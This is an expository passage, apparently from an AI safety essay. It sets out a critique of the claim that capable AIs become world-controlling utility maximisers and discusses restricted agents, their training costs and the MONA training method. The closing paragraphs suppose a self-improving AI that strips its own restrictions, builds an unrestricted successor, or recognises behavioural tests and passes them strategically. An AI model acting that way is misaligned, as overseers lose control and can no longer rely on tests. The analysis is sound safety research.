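The leverage penalty is meant for an agent that cares about the whole world without limit. According to a familiar argument in AI safety, powerful AIs will be close to this kind of agent. The reasoning is that nobody can exploit a useful AI for long, so it must act as if it maximised some utility function, and a utility maximiser will try to gain as much control over the world as it can.

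A critic of this argument wrote in 2026 that the second step doesn't follow, because a utility function can score an agent's own acts as well as the state of the world. Suppose a trading program called A maximises only profit. A second program scores 1 for copying A whenever A would make a legal trade, and for doing nothing whenever A would break the law. Any other act scores 0. The second program maximises a utility function, but breaking the law or taking over a bank would not raise its score. Similarly, chess programs play far better than any human, but they consider only legal moves and never try to hack into the computer that runs the game.

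Scores between 0 and 1 keep the sums finite but don't necessarily protect the program from bad advice. For example, the copy pays the stranger in the alley if A would pay him and paying him is legal.

The critic accepts that agents of this kind may cost more to train, since profit is easier to measure than whether an act is acceptable. One method is to train an unrestricted agent first, then train another to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. This might roughly double the cost, which a company could afford. The method would be unsafe if the first agent was intelligent enough to do serious harm before anyone could copy it. Another method, called MONA, rewards an agent for the immediate result of each step and an overseer's opinion of that step, rather than directly for long-term results.

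Companies also have reason to prefer limited agents, because a system that miscalculates could lose their money or data. This reason weakens as AIs take on broader tasks, or if companies believe they are racing to build a superintelligence. The critic imagines Yudkowsky replying that agents with goals for the whole world would still be easier to train and more competitive, and would probably appear once AIs did AI research themselves. An AI that improved itself might also treat its restrictions as obstacles and remove them.

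Whether it would do so depends partly on what its utility function covers. If the trading program counts the legality of everything its successors do, then by Everitt and colleagues' argument it has a reason to build successors that obey the law. If it scores only its own acts, and writing a new trading program is legal, it can build a successor with no restrictions and still get a perfect score. The critic doesn't know how anyone could confirm that such preferences would survive as an AI became more capable. Behavioural tests may be enough for current language models, but not for a system that can recognise a test and has reasons to pass it.
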